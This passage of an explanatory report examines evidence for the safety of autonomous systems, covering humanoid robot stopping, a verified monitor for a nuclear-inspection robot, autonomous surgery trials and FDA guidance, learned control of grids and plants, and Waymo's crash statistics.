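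The evidence for brief knocks is weaker. The specification assumes people can tolerate at least twice as much force in a knock as in a squeeze. Researchers at the Fraunhofer IFF institute in Magdeburg have since struck volunteers with a pendulum to measure when impacts cause pain or bruising. Such studies mostly involve healthy adults, and older workers may bruise more easily.

Pressure limits can also rule out tools that the force limits would allow. A force of 140 newtons is acceptable on the chest, but applied through a corner with an area of one square centimetre, it exceeds the breastbone's pressure limit of 120 newtons per square centimetre. The assessment therefore has to include whatever the robot is holding, because a knife can injure someone even when the arm applies little force.

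### Robots that have to balance

Both methods rely on the robot being safe once it stops. This is a good assumption for an ordinary arm, because spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints and hold the arm in place when someone cuts the power or the electricity fails. This backup therefore works even when almost everything else has failed.

A walking humanoid robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, and it falls over if it loses power. The fall can be more dangerous than the movement that somebody wanted to stop. If a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples, its tip hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, more than ten times the speed in the table for contact with the chest. A robot whose knees buckle would fall more slowly, but a worker who presses the emergency stop may be standing in front of it.

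One solution is for the robot to crouch or sit before the power goes off. Its motors, sensors and balance control must keep working for another second or two to do this. Developers often train balance controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, mostly in simulation. The backup may then contain a learned component, which the design was meant to exclude.

Another solution is to keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them. That adds about the robot's height to the separation distance, and a humanoid that needs so much empty space loses much of its advantage in workplaces built for people. So far, companies have mostly kept humanoids in areas separate from workers.

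In 2025, a working group of ISO, the international standards body, began drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that actively balance. It was still a draft in late 2026. Until it is ready, general machinery rules apply, and manufacturers have to justify their own methods of stopping a humanoid under them.

### A monitor for nuclear inspection

The factory methods use certified equipment and fairly simple rules. Researchers are also trying to build verified monitors for robots that run on ordinary research software. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists the limited integration of formal verification with monitoring as a gap that recurs in four fields, including robotics and power systems.

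*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) tests an independent safety monitor on a small four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot uses ROS, a popular collection of robot software, to find its position, plan a route and avoid obstacles. This software is unverified and relies on estimates that are occasionally wrong. The monitor's only rule is to stop the robot immediately when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres.

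The monitor is a short program in a language designed for verification. It receives the distance to the nearest object from the robot's lidar, a laser distance sensor, and sends a stop signal if that distance is too small. A separate program passes the navigation software's speed commands to the wheels, but replaces them with zero when it receives a stop signal.

The researchers verified two properties:

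- Whenever the monitor believes that an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. A model checker, which explores every possible run of a program, confirmed this.
- After a stop request, the program that controls the wheels sends only zero speed, and otherwise it passes commands on unchanged. The researchers proved this for a model of the program, which they had written in a different language from the program itself.

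They then sent the robot around three inspection points, first in a simulated nuclear store and then in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In the simulation, the monitor had to intervene repeatedly, even after they adjusted the navigation software to stay farther from obstacles. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time.

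The proofs cover much less than the requirement. The word "eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker can't handle explicit times. The proofs also cover only the information the monitor holds, so they don't rule out a lidar that misses an obstacle or brakes that respond slowly. The rule also uses the same 5-centimetre distance at any speed. If the robot took 0.1 seconds to react and could slow by 2 metres per second every second, it could stop within 5 centimetres only from speeds below about 0.3 metres per second. A rule based on stopping distance, as in factories, would solve this.

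### What a monitor can detect

The robot's monitor and navigation software share one lidar and one computer. Benjumea and colleagues accept this for a prototype but want separate hardware in a final version. The shared hardware matters more than any flaw in the monitor's program. Suppose one dangerous approach in 100 happens because the lidar fails to detect the obstacle. The navigation software then drives the robot towards the obstacle, and the monitor doesn't intervene because it relies on the same lidar. Even a monitor with a flawless program can therefore prevent at most 99 in 100 collisions.

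Fighter jets have had the same problem. In May 2023, an F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after takeoff in South Korea. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), the fault disabled equipment including the main navigation system and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) within 30 seconds. The pilot most needed an automatic recovery then, because he was flying in cloud with contradictory instruments. He ejected safely at 710 feet.

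A sensor can also stop working in the situation it is there for. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot became disoriented at night and died when his aircraft crashed in Michigan. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that the aircraft had a ground warning but no automatic recovery. The warning relied on a radar on the aircraft's underside to measure its height. In a steep, banked dive, the radar no longer pointed at the ground, so the pilot would have received no warning. At one point in the dive, an immediate 7g pull would have saved the aircraft with a loss of about 2,000 feet of altitude.

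Auto GCAS avoids this weakness because, according to AFRL, it relies on GPS and a digital terrain map. But the Michigan aircraft's GPS tracked no satellites during the flight, so Auto GCAS might not have been available either.

Auto GCAS switches itself off when a subsystem fails. This is sensible with an alert pilot on board, since a false reading could make the system fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. If a machine has no supervisor, nobody can take over, so losing the monitor must be treated as an emergency in itself.

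The surroundings also determine how simple a monitor can be. Auto GCAS only has to avoid the ground, which doesn't move and is already mapped. A car's monitor has to distinguish children and cyclists from harmless objects such as plastic bags, because it can't brake hard for everything. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that monitors for such systems usually need machine learning themselves to perceive their surroundings.

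Bloomfield and Rushby propose several layers, in which simpler monitors guard those that use learning, down to a layer of conventional engineering. They also want the layers to differ, so that one fault is less likely to make them all fail. This design reduces how much engineers must rely on any one network, but they still have to rely on it to some extent. A radar that detects a solid object ahead can support a simple braking rule, but it can't recognize that a police officer is waving the car to a halt. Where a simple monitor can't catch an error, the safety claim still depends on how often a learned component is wrong, which engineers have to measure by testing.

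### When stopping isn't safe

A monitor also needs a safe fallback for the machine. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the usual choices are stopping for ground vehicles, circling for aeroplanes and entering a safe orbit for spacecraft. Auto GCAS has an easier task because it only has to point the aircraft away from the ground for a few seconds before the pilot resumes control.

Stopping can be the wrong response even for a slow robot. Benjumea and colleagues note that their robot might stop next to a hazard or, in a nuclear store, block the route people need in an emergency. They conclude that a full safety argument has to define which states are safe and how the robot recovers from unsafe ones.

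A car on a city street can usually stop without much danger. On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle for traffic moving at 70 miles per hour, so the backup has to bring it to the hard shoulder or the next exit. If that takes one minute at 60 miles per hour, the car travels a mile on its backup. It may have to change lanes on the way, which requires working sensors and a way to recognise other vehicles. The backup then starts to resemble the driving system it is supposed to replace, and becomes almost as hard to verify.

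Designers can reduce the problem by limiting the vehicle to roads with a hard shoulder, or by fitting a second set of sensors, brakes and steering. But hard shoulders are sometimes closed or occupied, and a second set costs money and can share faults with the first.

Choosing a safe response is even harder in surgery because it depends on the step of the operation, so a single fixed manoeuvre like the F-16's isn't enough. When a robot is holding a clamp on a bleeding artery, freezing may be right and letting go could kill the patient. If it freezes with a blade against tissue, the patient's breathing can push the tissue onto the blade. Pulling every instrument out is also dangerous if one of them is holding something closed.

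Engineers could define a separate response for each step and prove that the arm carries it out. This would gain time, but a patient with an open wound can't wait indefinitely. With today's systems, a surgeon has to finish the operation, and must be close enough to take over and know what the robot has already done.

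## Trials in surgery, power grids and process plants

Researchers have tested autonomous surgery mostly on pigs or pig organs, while some chemical plants already let machine-learning software adjust valves. The trials differ widely in how autonomous the software is, and a good result is stronger evidence when nobody had to approve each action.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

The most widely used scale for surgical robots has five levels:

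| Level | Name | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot assistance | Gives the surgeon finer movement, while the surgeon keeps complete control |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out a specific subtask under the surgeon's supervision |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Carries out entire tasks, while the surgeon watches and can intervene |
| 4 | High autonomy | Carries out complete procedures with minimal human intervention |
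| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement |

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied this scale to every surgical robot that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. Most approved robots are at the bottom of the scale, with 86% at level 1 and 6% at level 3, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*. The da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, is at level 1 because a surgeon at a console controls every movement.

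*Surgery 4.0* puts laser eye surgery at level 4, because the lasers cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye. It also puts robots that mill bone for an implant at level 4. These machines look closer to level 3 by the definitions in the table, since each carries out one step of a procedure under supervision.

IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical equipment, offers a way around this dispute by dividing autonomy into four functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists them as generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A bone-milling robot executes a plan the surgeon has already approved, and the bone keeps its shape while the robot cuts. This is closer to the automation of a driverless railway than to the autonomy of a driverless car.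 A robot that clips a duct has to select its next position from a live image, because the tissue may have moved when the robot last touched it. Years of safe bone milling are therefore weak evidence that a robot can operate safely on soft tissue.

Moon Surgical's Maestro uses machine learning to recognise surgical instruments and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in view, according to *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation by an FDA official (Agler, 2026). If it follows the wrong instrument, the surgeon sees the mistake at once and nothing has been cut. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a more autonomous dental robot, which plans the position of an implant from a scan, tracks small movements of the patient's head with infrared cameras, and then drills the site and places the implant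 itself. In spinal surgery, most established systems only hold or restrict a guide while the surgeon drills, according to *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*.

### Eight gallbladders

One of the most ambitious tests on soft tissue used pig gallbladders outside the body. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a controller for the da Vinci that clips and cuts the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it. A surgeon has to divide both before removing the gallbladder.

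The controller has two levels, each a neural network. The upper network processes the camera images and sends the lower one an instruction in ordinary English about every three seconds. According to the project's page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), the upper network produces two instructions and a flag that determines which one is sent. The task instruction names the next job, such as placing a clip, and the corrective instruction describes a small adjustment, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower network turns the instruction it receives into movements of the instruments.

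Both levels learned by imitation. The published data set, *ImitateCholec*, contains more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, totalling about 20 hours, or roughly four seconds per demonstration on average. The people recording them also deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and then showed it how to recover. The flag was on for these recordings and off for the ordinary ones, so the upper network learned when a correction was needed.

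The data set divides the work into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the gallbladder. It then places three clips on each tube and makes one cut, with every approach and every retreat counted as a separate task:

> 1 + 2 tubes × 4 actions × 2 movements = 17

Kim and colleagues tested the controller on eight gallbladders that were not in the training data. It completed all 17 tasks on each one without human correction. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot still paused for people to load clips and change tools.

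Small failure rates compound over a long procedure. If each task succeeded 99% of the time, and one failure ruined the operation, only 84% of operations would succeed. Raising that to 99% would require each task to succeed about 99.94% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore aimed for a robot that recovers from its errors rather than one that never makes any. Videos on the project's page show the robot missing the gallbladder with its gripper and trying again, and overshooting a tube with the clip applier and coming back. In another, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before the upper network redirects it to one. That correction matters most, because a clip on the wrong structure can cause a serious injury.

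The corrections are encouraging, but they don't add statistical evidence that the operation is safe. Suppose the robot made five errors in each of the eight operations and corrected all 40. At 95% confidence, it could still fail to correct up to about 7% of its errors. With five errors per operation, up to 31% of operations would then fail, which is the same limit obtained from counting eight successful operations.

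Axel Krieger, who helped to develop the system, said in Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* that it moves the field towards robots that "truly understand surgical procedures". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it covered the clipping and cutting but not the dissection that exposes the two tubes, when a surgeon has to work out which is which. Nearly all surgical bile duct injuries come from misidentifying a duct. The organs also had no blood flow and didn't move with a patient's breathing. The researchers added red dye to imitate blood, and the controller still performed well although it had never seen the dye in training. That is good evidence that it tolerates a change in appearance, but not much evidence about how it would handle a bleeding artery, which needs a response within seconds.

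### Operations on live animals

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which Krieger also helped to develop, had operated on live tissue earlier, in a more structured task. It sewed pig intestine together under supervision in 2016, according to *From the operating room to the cloud*. In 2022 its developers reported that it had done the same operation by keyhole surgery in four live pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that the robot's stitches were more evenly spaced than those of expert surgeons and took more consistent bites of tissue.

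STAR relied on markers on the tissue and a plan that an operator chose before the sewing began, whereas SRT-H needs neither. Four animals were enough to compare the stitching, because each animal supplies many stitches, but they give only four results on leaks from the join, which are the harm to avoid.

A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) has since tested several robotic skills in one live pig. According to CUHK, these were pulling tissue aside, picking up gauze and clipping a blood vessel. CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* describes how the robot learned the skills in simulation and then used them on real tissue. The pig weighed about 30 kilograms, according to MedTech Spectrum, and the robot had only its stereo camera to guide it. The robot worked in a "supervised autonomy" mode. The result shows that skills learned in a simulator can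 work in a living body, which was far from certain, but a test on one pig is not enough to estimate how often they would fail.

Dou Qi, who leads the Hong Kong project, told Yicai Global in *AI Progress to Make Surgical Robots a Bigger Presence in Hospitals* that the project next aims to move from level 2, which Dou describes as single steps, to level 3, which Dou describes as longer and more complicated sequences. By that definition, SRT-H would already be near level 3, though only on dead tissue.

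More recent work has given the robot the job of the surgeon's assistant. In the live-pig trials in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot moved the camera by itself while surgeons removed a kidney. The study also included a simulated gallbladder removal in which one surgeon worked with the robot and with human assistants of three levels of experience. Using the same surgeon throughout was sensible, because differences between surgeons could have hidden the effect of the assistant. An autonomous assistant is much easier to make safe than an autonomous surgeon, since a human still does the cutting.

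In 2026 surgeons also operated on pigs with humanoid robots. The surgeons steered the robots themselves, so the operations provide evidence about the robots' arms and hands but not about their autonomy.

### How many operations a trial would need

If a robot succeeds in n operations out of n, the highest failure rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

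This is the exact form of the zero-failure rule for separate operations. The approximation 3/n works well for long runs, but for eight operations it gives 37.5%, which is too high.

| Operations, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

SRT-H's eight successes are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost one in three, though the true rate may be far lower. Surgeons injure the bile duct in three to five of every 1,000 operations, so eight operations by an average surgeon would almost always go well too. To support a claim that the robot does no worse, a trial would need between 600 and 1,000 operations without this injury. The operations would also have to include the dissection and be done on people, or on something that predicts results in people.

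Comparing the robot directly with surgeons takes many more patients. If surgeons injure the duct in four of every 1,000 operations and the robot in two, a randomised trial would need about 11,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

There are enough patients for either trial, since surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, or roughly 1,000 every half day. Justifying the first hundred operations is harder. A trial would have to begin with a surgeon at the robot's side, ready to stop it. If the surgeon prevents every injury by stopping the robot whenever a clip looks doubtful, the trial shows only that the surgeon and the robot are safe together. To learn how the robot would do alone, independent reviewers would have to watch the recordings and judge which interventions prevented an injury, and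 they won't always agree.

Much of the evidence could come from ordinary surgery, with the robot doing nothing while its software marks where it would place each clip. Reviewers could then compare those choices with the anatomy the surgeon found. Thousands of patients could contribute at no added risk. Such a study would test whether the software can tell the ducts apart, but not how tissue responds to the robot's own pulling and cutting. A surgeon's dissection may also make the anatomy clearer than the robot's would. But software that picked the wrong duct even a few times in 1,000 operations would be unfit to place clips.

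### What the FDA has asked for

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on surgical robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. The 50-page document covers control delays, the accuracy of instrument movements, software, clinical data, training and other topics (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). It excludes autonomous systems, although the agency thinks some of the recommendations may be relevant to them (Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, 2026).

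The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous systems on 2 and 3 December 2026. The programme included terminology, technical considerations, benefits and risks, and future policy. The agency's announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), describes the aim as an exchange of ideas that could help the FDA evaluate such devices. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, and that advances in several fields have accelerated their autonomous capabilities. The workshop was a step towards a standard of evidence but did not set one, and a company that wants to sell an autonomous surgical robot still has no published number of operations to aim for.

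Agler's August presentation is more specific about the kinds of evidence. It lists bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, validation of the algorithm, tests of precision and accuracy, and human factors testing, which examines how people use a device and what mistakes they make with it. Human factors testing responds to several of the risks Agler identifies. A machine may complete a wrong action before the user can interrupt it. Clinicians may defer to the machine when it is wrong, or lose track of what it is doing because they have less to do themselves. Experiments found these weaknesses in people who supervise cars and aircraft, and a trial that counts the surgeon as a safeguard ought to measure them.

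Adding autonomy can also change a device's legal route to market. Many moderate-risk devices reach American hospitals because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Agler warns that a device in this class may need full premarket approval once it has autonomous functions, which requires its maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly. This seems right for a robot that chooses where to cut, since no equivalent device exists. According to Covington's (2026) summary of a separate FDA discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, risk generally rises as software becomes more autonomous and as the consequences of a wrong output get worse.

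Whether simulation can replace some of the operations in a trial remains unsettled. Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to address questions about simulation and animal testing in the draft guidance, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The answer greatly affects the cost of autonomy. If a simulator could replace 900 of the 1,000 operations, a small company could manage a trial. But someone would first have to show that simulated tissue tears, bleeds and hides a duct as often as real tissue does.

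These questions are still open, but ARPA-H, a US agency that funds medical research, has announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside blood vessels. The case for autonomy is stronger for strokes than for gallbladder surgery, because brain tissue dies while a patient travels to a specialist. It may be right to compare such a robot with late treatment or none, rather than with an expert surgeon.

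### Power grids in simulation and as advice

Grid operators have used automatic control for decades. Relays disconnect overloaded lines, and simple controllers adjust generation as demand changes. People in control rooms still decide how to reroute power when a line fails, and researchers have been trying to train software to do this.

The best-known tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French grid operator RTE has organised since 2019. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest. Programs controlled a simulated grid through week-long scenarios, making a decision every five minutes. They could reconnect lines, change the connections inside substations and adjust generators. In one track, an adversary disconnected lines without warning. When a line stayed overloaded, it tripped and its power moved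 to other lines, which could trip in turn until the grid collapsed.

A team from Baidu, the Chinese technology company, won both tracks, but its software still let the grid collapse in some scenarios. Strong entries tended to take no action until a line came close to its limit, and to test a proposed action in the simulator before using it. That test works like a safety monitor, provided the simulator accurately predicts the next few minutes.

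A 2021 competition added a requirement, unusual in tests of autonomy, that programs warn a human operator before losing control of the grid and identify the part in trouble. Each alarm used up some of a limited allowance of the operator's attention. Such warnings would be valuable in a real control room, but only if they left the operator enough time to act. The contest used a fixed rule to judge whether alarms came early enough, and didn't test whether a person who had been watching a quiet screen for hours could use them.

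*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype in a control centre in Jiangsu province, China. The prototype exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and proposed settings to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. The researchers evaluated these proposals on recorded states of the actual grid, which provide better evidence than an invented grid because they include real demand, faults and unusual configurations. However, they still used a grid model to calculate each proposal's effect, so an error in the model would affect both the proposal and its score.

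### Direct control of plants

Google's data centres are a well-documented case of software moving from advice to control. In 2016, software from Google's AI company DeepMind recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Staff decided whether to use them, but found that carrying them out took too much effort. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a second version that controls the equipment directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software picks the combination that uses the least energy within safety limits, and the local control system checks that choice against its own limits before applying it.

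Operators could take back control at any time, and they confined the software to a narrower range than the equipment allowed. The software saved about 12% of the cooling energy at first and around 30% after some months. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) later reported savings of 9% and 13% in two commercial buildings. The worst outcome in these trials was mild, because an overheated server shuts down and nobody was near hazardous materials such as a tank of solvent.

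The chemical industry's leading example is a distillation column in Japan that the control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let reinforcement learning software run for 35 days in January and February 2022. The software, which was first trained on a simulator, had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product pure while using waste heat for as much of the column's heating as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed this, so operators had adjusted the valves by hand before the trial.

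The trial was successful, and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the software permanently in March 2023 after about a year of use. By then it had worked in both summer and winter, and had cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. Yokogawa has since installed several controllers of the same kind at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they regulate acid gas removal. The companies report that steam and solvent use fell by 10% to 15%.

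This trial put a learned component in direct control of hazardous equipment, which has no equivalent in surgery, but it is much weaker as evidence of safety. A full year without a dangerous failure supports a limit of one such failure in about 2,900 hours. The lowest safety integrity level for a function in continuous use allows at most one in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate on a single column would take 34 years without a dangerous failure. The software doesn't need to meet this standard if a separate shutdown system protects the plant.

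The controller can still affect the risk through how often it makes the shutdown necessary. The reactor in the earlier example overheated once in ten years. If a new controller lost control once a year instead, the same shutdown would leave the worker with ten times the risk. Trial reports should give the number of alarms and shutdowns under the software and under the operators it replaced. Energy savings don't show how often these occur, and may even come from running closer to a limit.

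### Nuclear and fusion reactors

Fusion researchers have also given learned software direct control. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network in simulation and then connected it to an experimental fusion device in Lausanne. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the hot plasma in several shapes the researchers had specified. No person could supervise decisions at that speed, but each experiment lasts only a few seconds. Fusion also has no chain reaction that could run away. If control fails, the plasma cools and the reaction stops, although a large machine could suffer expensive damage.

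Control errors are more serious in a fission reactor, and researchers have mainly used simulated ones. In *Nuclear Microreactor Transient and Load-Following Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues used software to turn the drums that regulate a small simulated reactor so that its power followed a changing demand. The software tracked demand more closely than a conventional controller in short runs but less closely in 300-minute runs, where it still stayed within 1% of the target.

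The long runs were harder because of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and builds up over hours. The software had trained only on short runs, in which xenon hardly matters. It is reassuring that the software lost little accuracy on the long runs, but the researchers knew about xenon and had included it in the simulator. The test could not have revealed errors caused by a slow effect that the simulator left out.

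### Why evidence differs between the fields

Process plants collect data quickly. ENEOS Materials' column produced more hours of autonomous operation in its first two days than SRT-H did in all eight of its procedures. But the plant's hours resemble one another, because a year at one column includes only one summer, one winter and perhaps a handful of serious disturbances, whereas each new patient tests a surgical robot on different anatomy. A regulator would therefore learn more about a surgical robot from a thousand operations than an engineer learns about a controller from a thousand quiet hours.

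Models of plants are also better than models of surgery, because the equations for heat, flow and electric current are well established and engineers can correct them with years of sensor records. Engineers can then simulate rare disturbances and weight the results by how often each occurs. Nobody has a comparable model of how an inflamed gallbladder will tear, so a surgical trial has to include enough patients for the rare cases to occur.

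Plant models handle combinations of failures poorly. Grid operators normally keep the system in a state that can survive the loss of any single line or generator, and software can check this with one calculation per item. A grid with 1,000 of these items has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 166 million groups of three. A cascade may involve dozens of failures, and their order and timing matter. In April 2025, rising voltages disconnected one generator after another in Spain, and within seconds most of Spain and Portugal had lost power. European grid operators had not seen a blackout of that type before. Earlier cascades would have provided few examples for training software or testing it.

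A chemical plant can be shut down safely when its controller meets conditions it can't handle. The shutdown cuts the heat, and the loss is mostly money. A power grid has no such safe state, because shutting it down causes a blackout, and neither does a patient in the middle of an operation. The success at ENEOS Materials is therefore a good precedent for other plants with an independent, tested shutdown, but a poor one for handing over a national grid, where the controller has to keep working through a disturbance it has never seen.

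## The safety record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis have produced far more evidence from ordinary service than any other autonomous system that works in open surroundings. Most of it comes from Waymo, which provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. By the end of that month, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 90% of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

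Waymo compares this record with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences the company publishes.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

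Chance could shift the injury result by about three percentage points either way. The result for serious injuries is less certain. A fleet with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 serious-injury crashes could plausibly have had three, so the real reduction in these crashes could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

### How the comparison works

Waymo gets the data on its own crashes from the reports that a federal order requires it to file with NHTSA. It counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone was hurt at any point in it, inside or outside the taxi. For the most serious category, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash if police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death.

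The company leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which the car was legally parked. Police statistics also omit such vehicles, so the comparison is consistent. But it can't show whether driverless cars are more likely than human drivers to make a cyclist swerve and fall without any contact.

The human crash rates come from police records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the counties where the taxis operate. Waymo adjusts them for road type and district but can't adjust for the time of day, because the traffic counts are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if the taxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the human benchmark is slightly too low for a fair comparison.

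Without the 32% correction for unreported injury crashes, the figure for human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The airbag figures include no such correction and still show an 82% reduction, so the result doesn't depend on the correction.

The estimated safety advantage of driverless cars depends more on the area chosen for the human benchmark than on the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurers' research body IIHS, puts the human rate there at 1.27. The study doesn't correct for unreported crashes, but doing so would raise its figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since the study uses the whole urban area, including Oakland,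 while Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the busy streets where its taxis work. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its human benchmark and 47% below the study's uncorrected figure. Waymo's benchmark is the fairer comparison for a taxi that mostly stays in the city.

Differences in human crash rates also explain much of the variation between cities. Waymo reports that its cars have 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco, but its cars' own crash rates differ much less between the two cities than the human rates do.

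The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo says it ignores fault because fault is a legal question. Counting every crash also includes those that a car helped to cause but was not blamed for. For example, if a car brakes for a shadow and the driver behind runs into it, the law will often blame that driver. However, the count also includes crashes that no driver could have prevented, which makes both records look worse.

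### Which crashes the cars avoid

The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly. Waymo's data through June 2026 cover nearly five times the distance and show the same pattern:

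| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

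Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have happened at intersections. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, told Waymo that this result was particularly positive because intersections remain a significant danger, especially for people outside cars.

Waymo's record improved least for rear-end crashes, which now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably ran into the taxi. Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo was in front in 13 and behind in two. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, so there is no sign that the taxis are more prone to being hit this way, although abrupt braking could cause such crashes. With only 13 cases, the data are also barely compatible with no difference.

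### Insurance claims

Insurance records provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Jang summarises a study by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered 25.3 million driverless miles. Other people made nine claims for property damage, 88% fewer than the 75 or so expected for human drivers in the same areas, and two for bodily injury, 92% fewer than the expected 25 or so.

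Claims take fault into account, because the claimant has to argue that Waymo is liable. Injured people also have a financial reason to come forward, whatever the company would prefer. But there were only two injury claims, and allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%.

Because the average car on the road is old, the study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so modern safety equipment can explain only a small part of the difference.

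### A count by outsiders

Teoh and colleagues read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars, from July 2021 to the end of 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This let them avoid estimating how many crashes people fail to report. Only 22% of the crashes met the test, even counting the doubtful cases.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Crash rates differ between cities, and Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix, while most of the human miles were elsewhere. When each city's human rate is weighted by Waymo's mileage there, Waymo's rate is still 67% lower.

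The method relies on judgement, which the researchers call perhaps its chief limitation. Police had some involvement in 16% of the crashes they rejected. If 16% of Waymo's rejected driverless crashes belonged in the count, the count would rise from 64 to about 113, and the rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

By city, the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was about the same as that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes there.

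### How little the record shows about deaths

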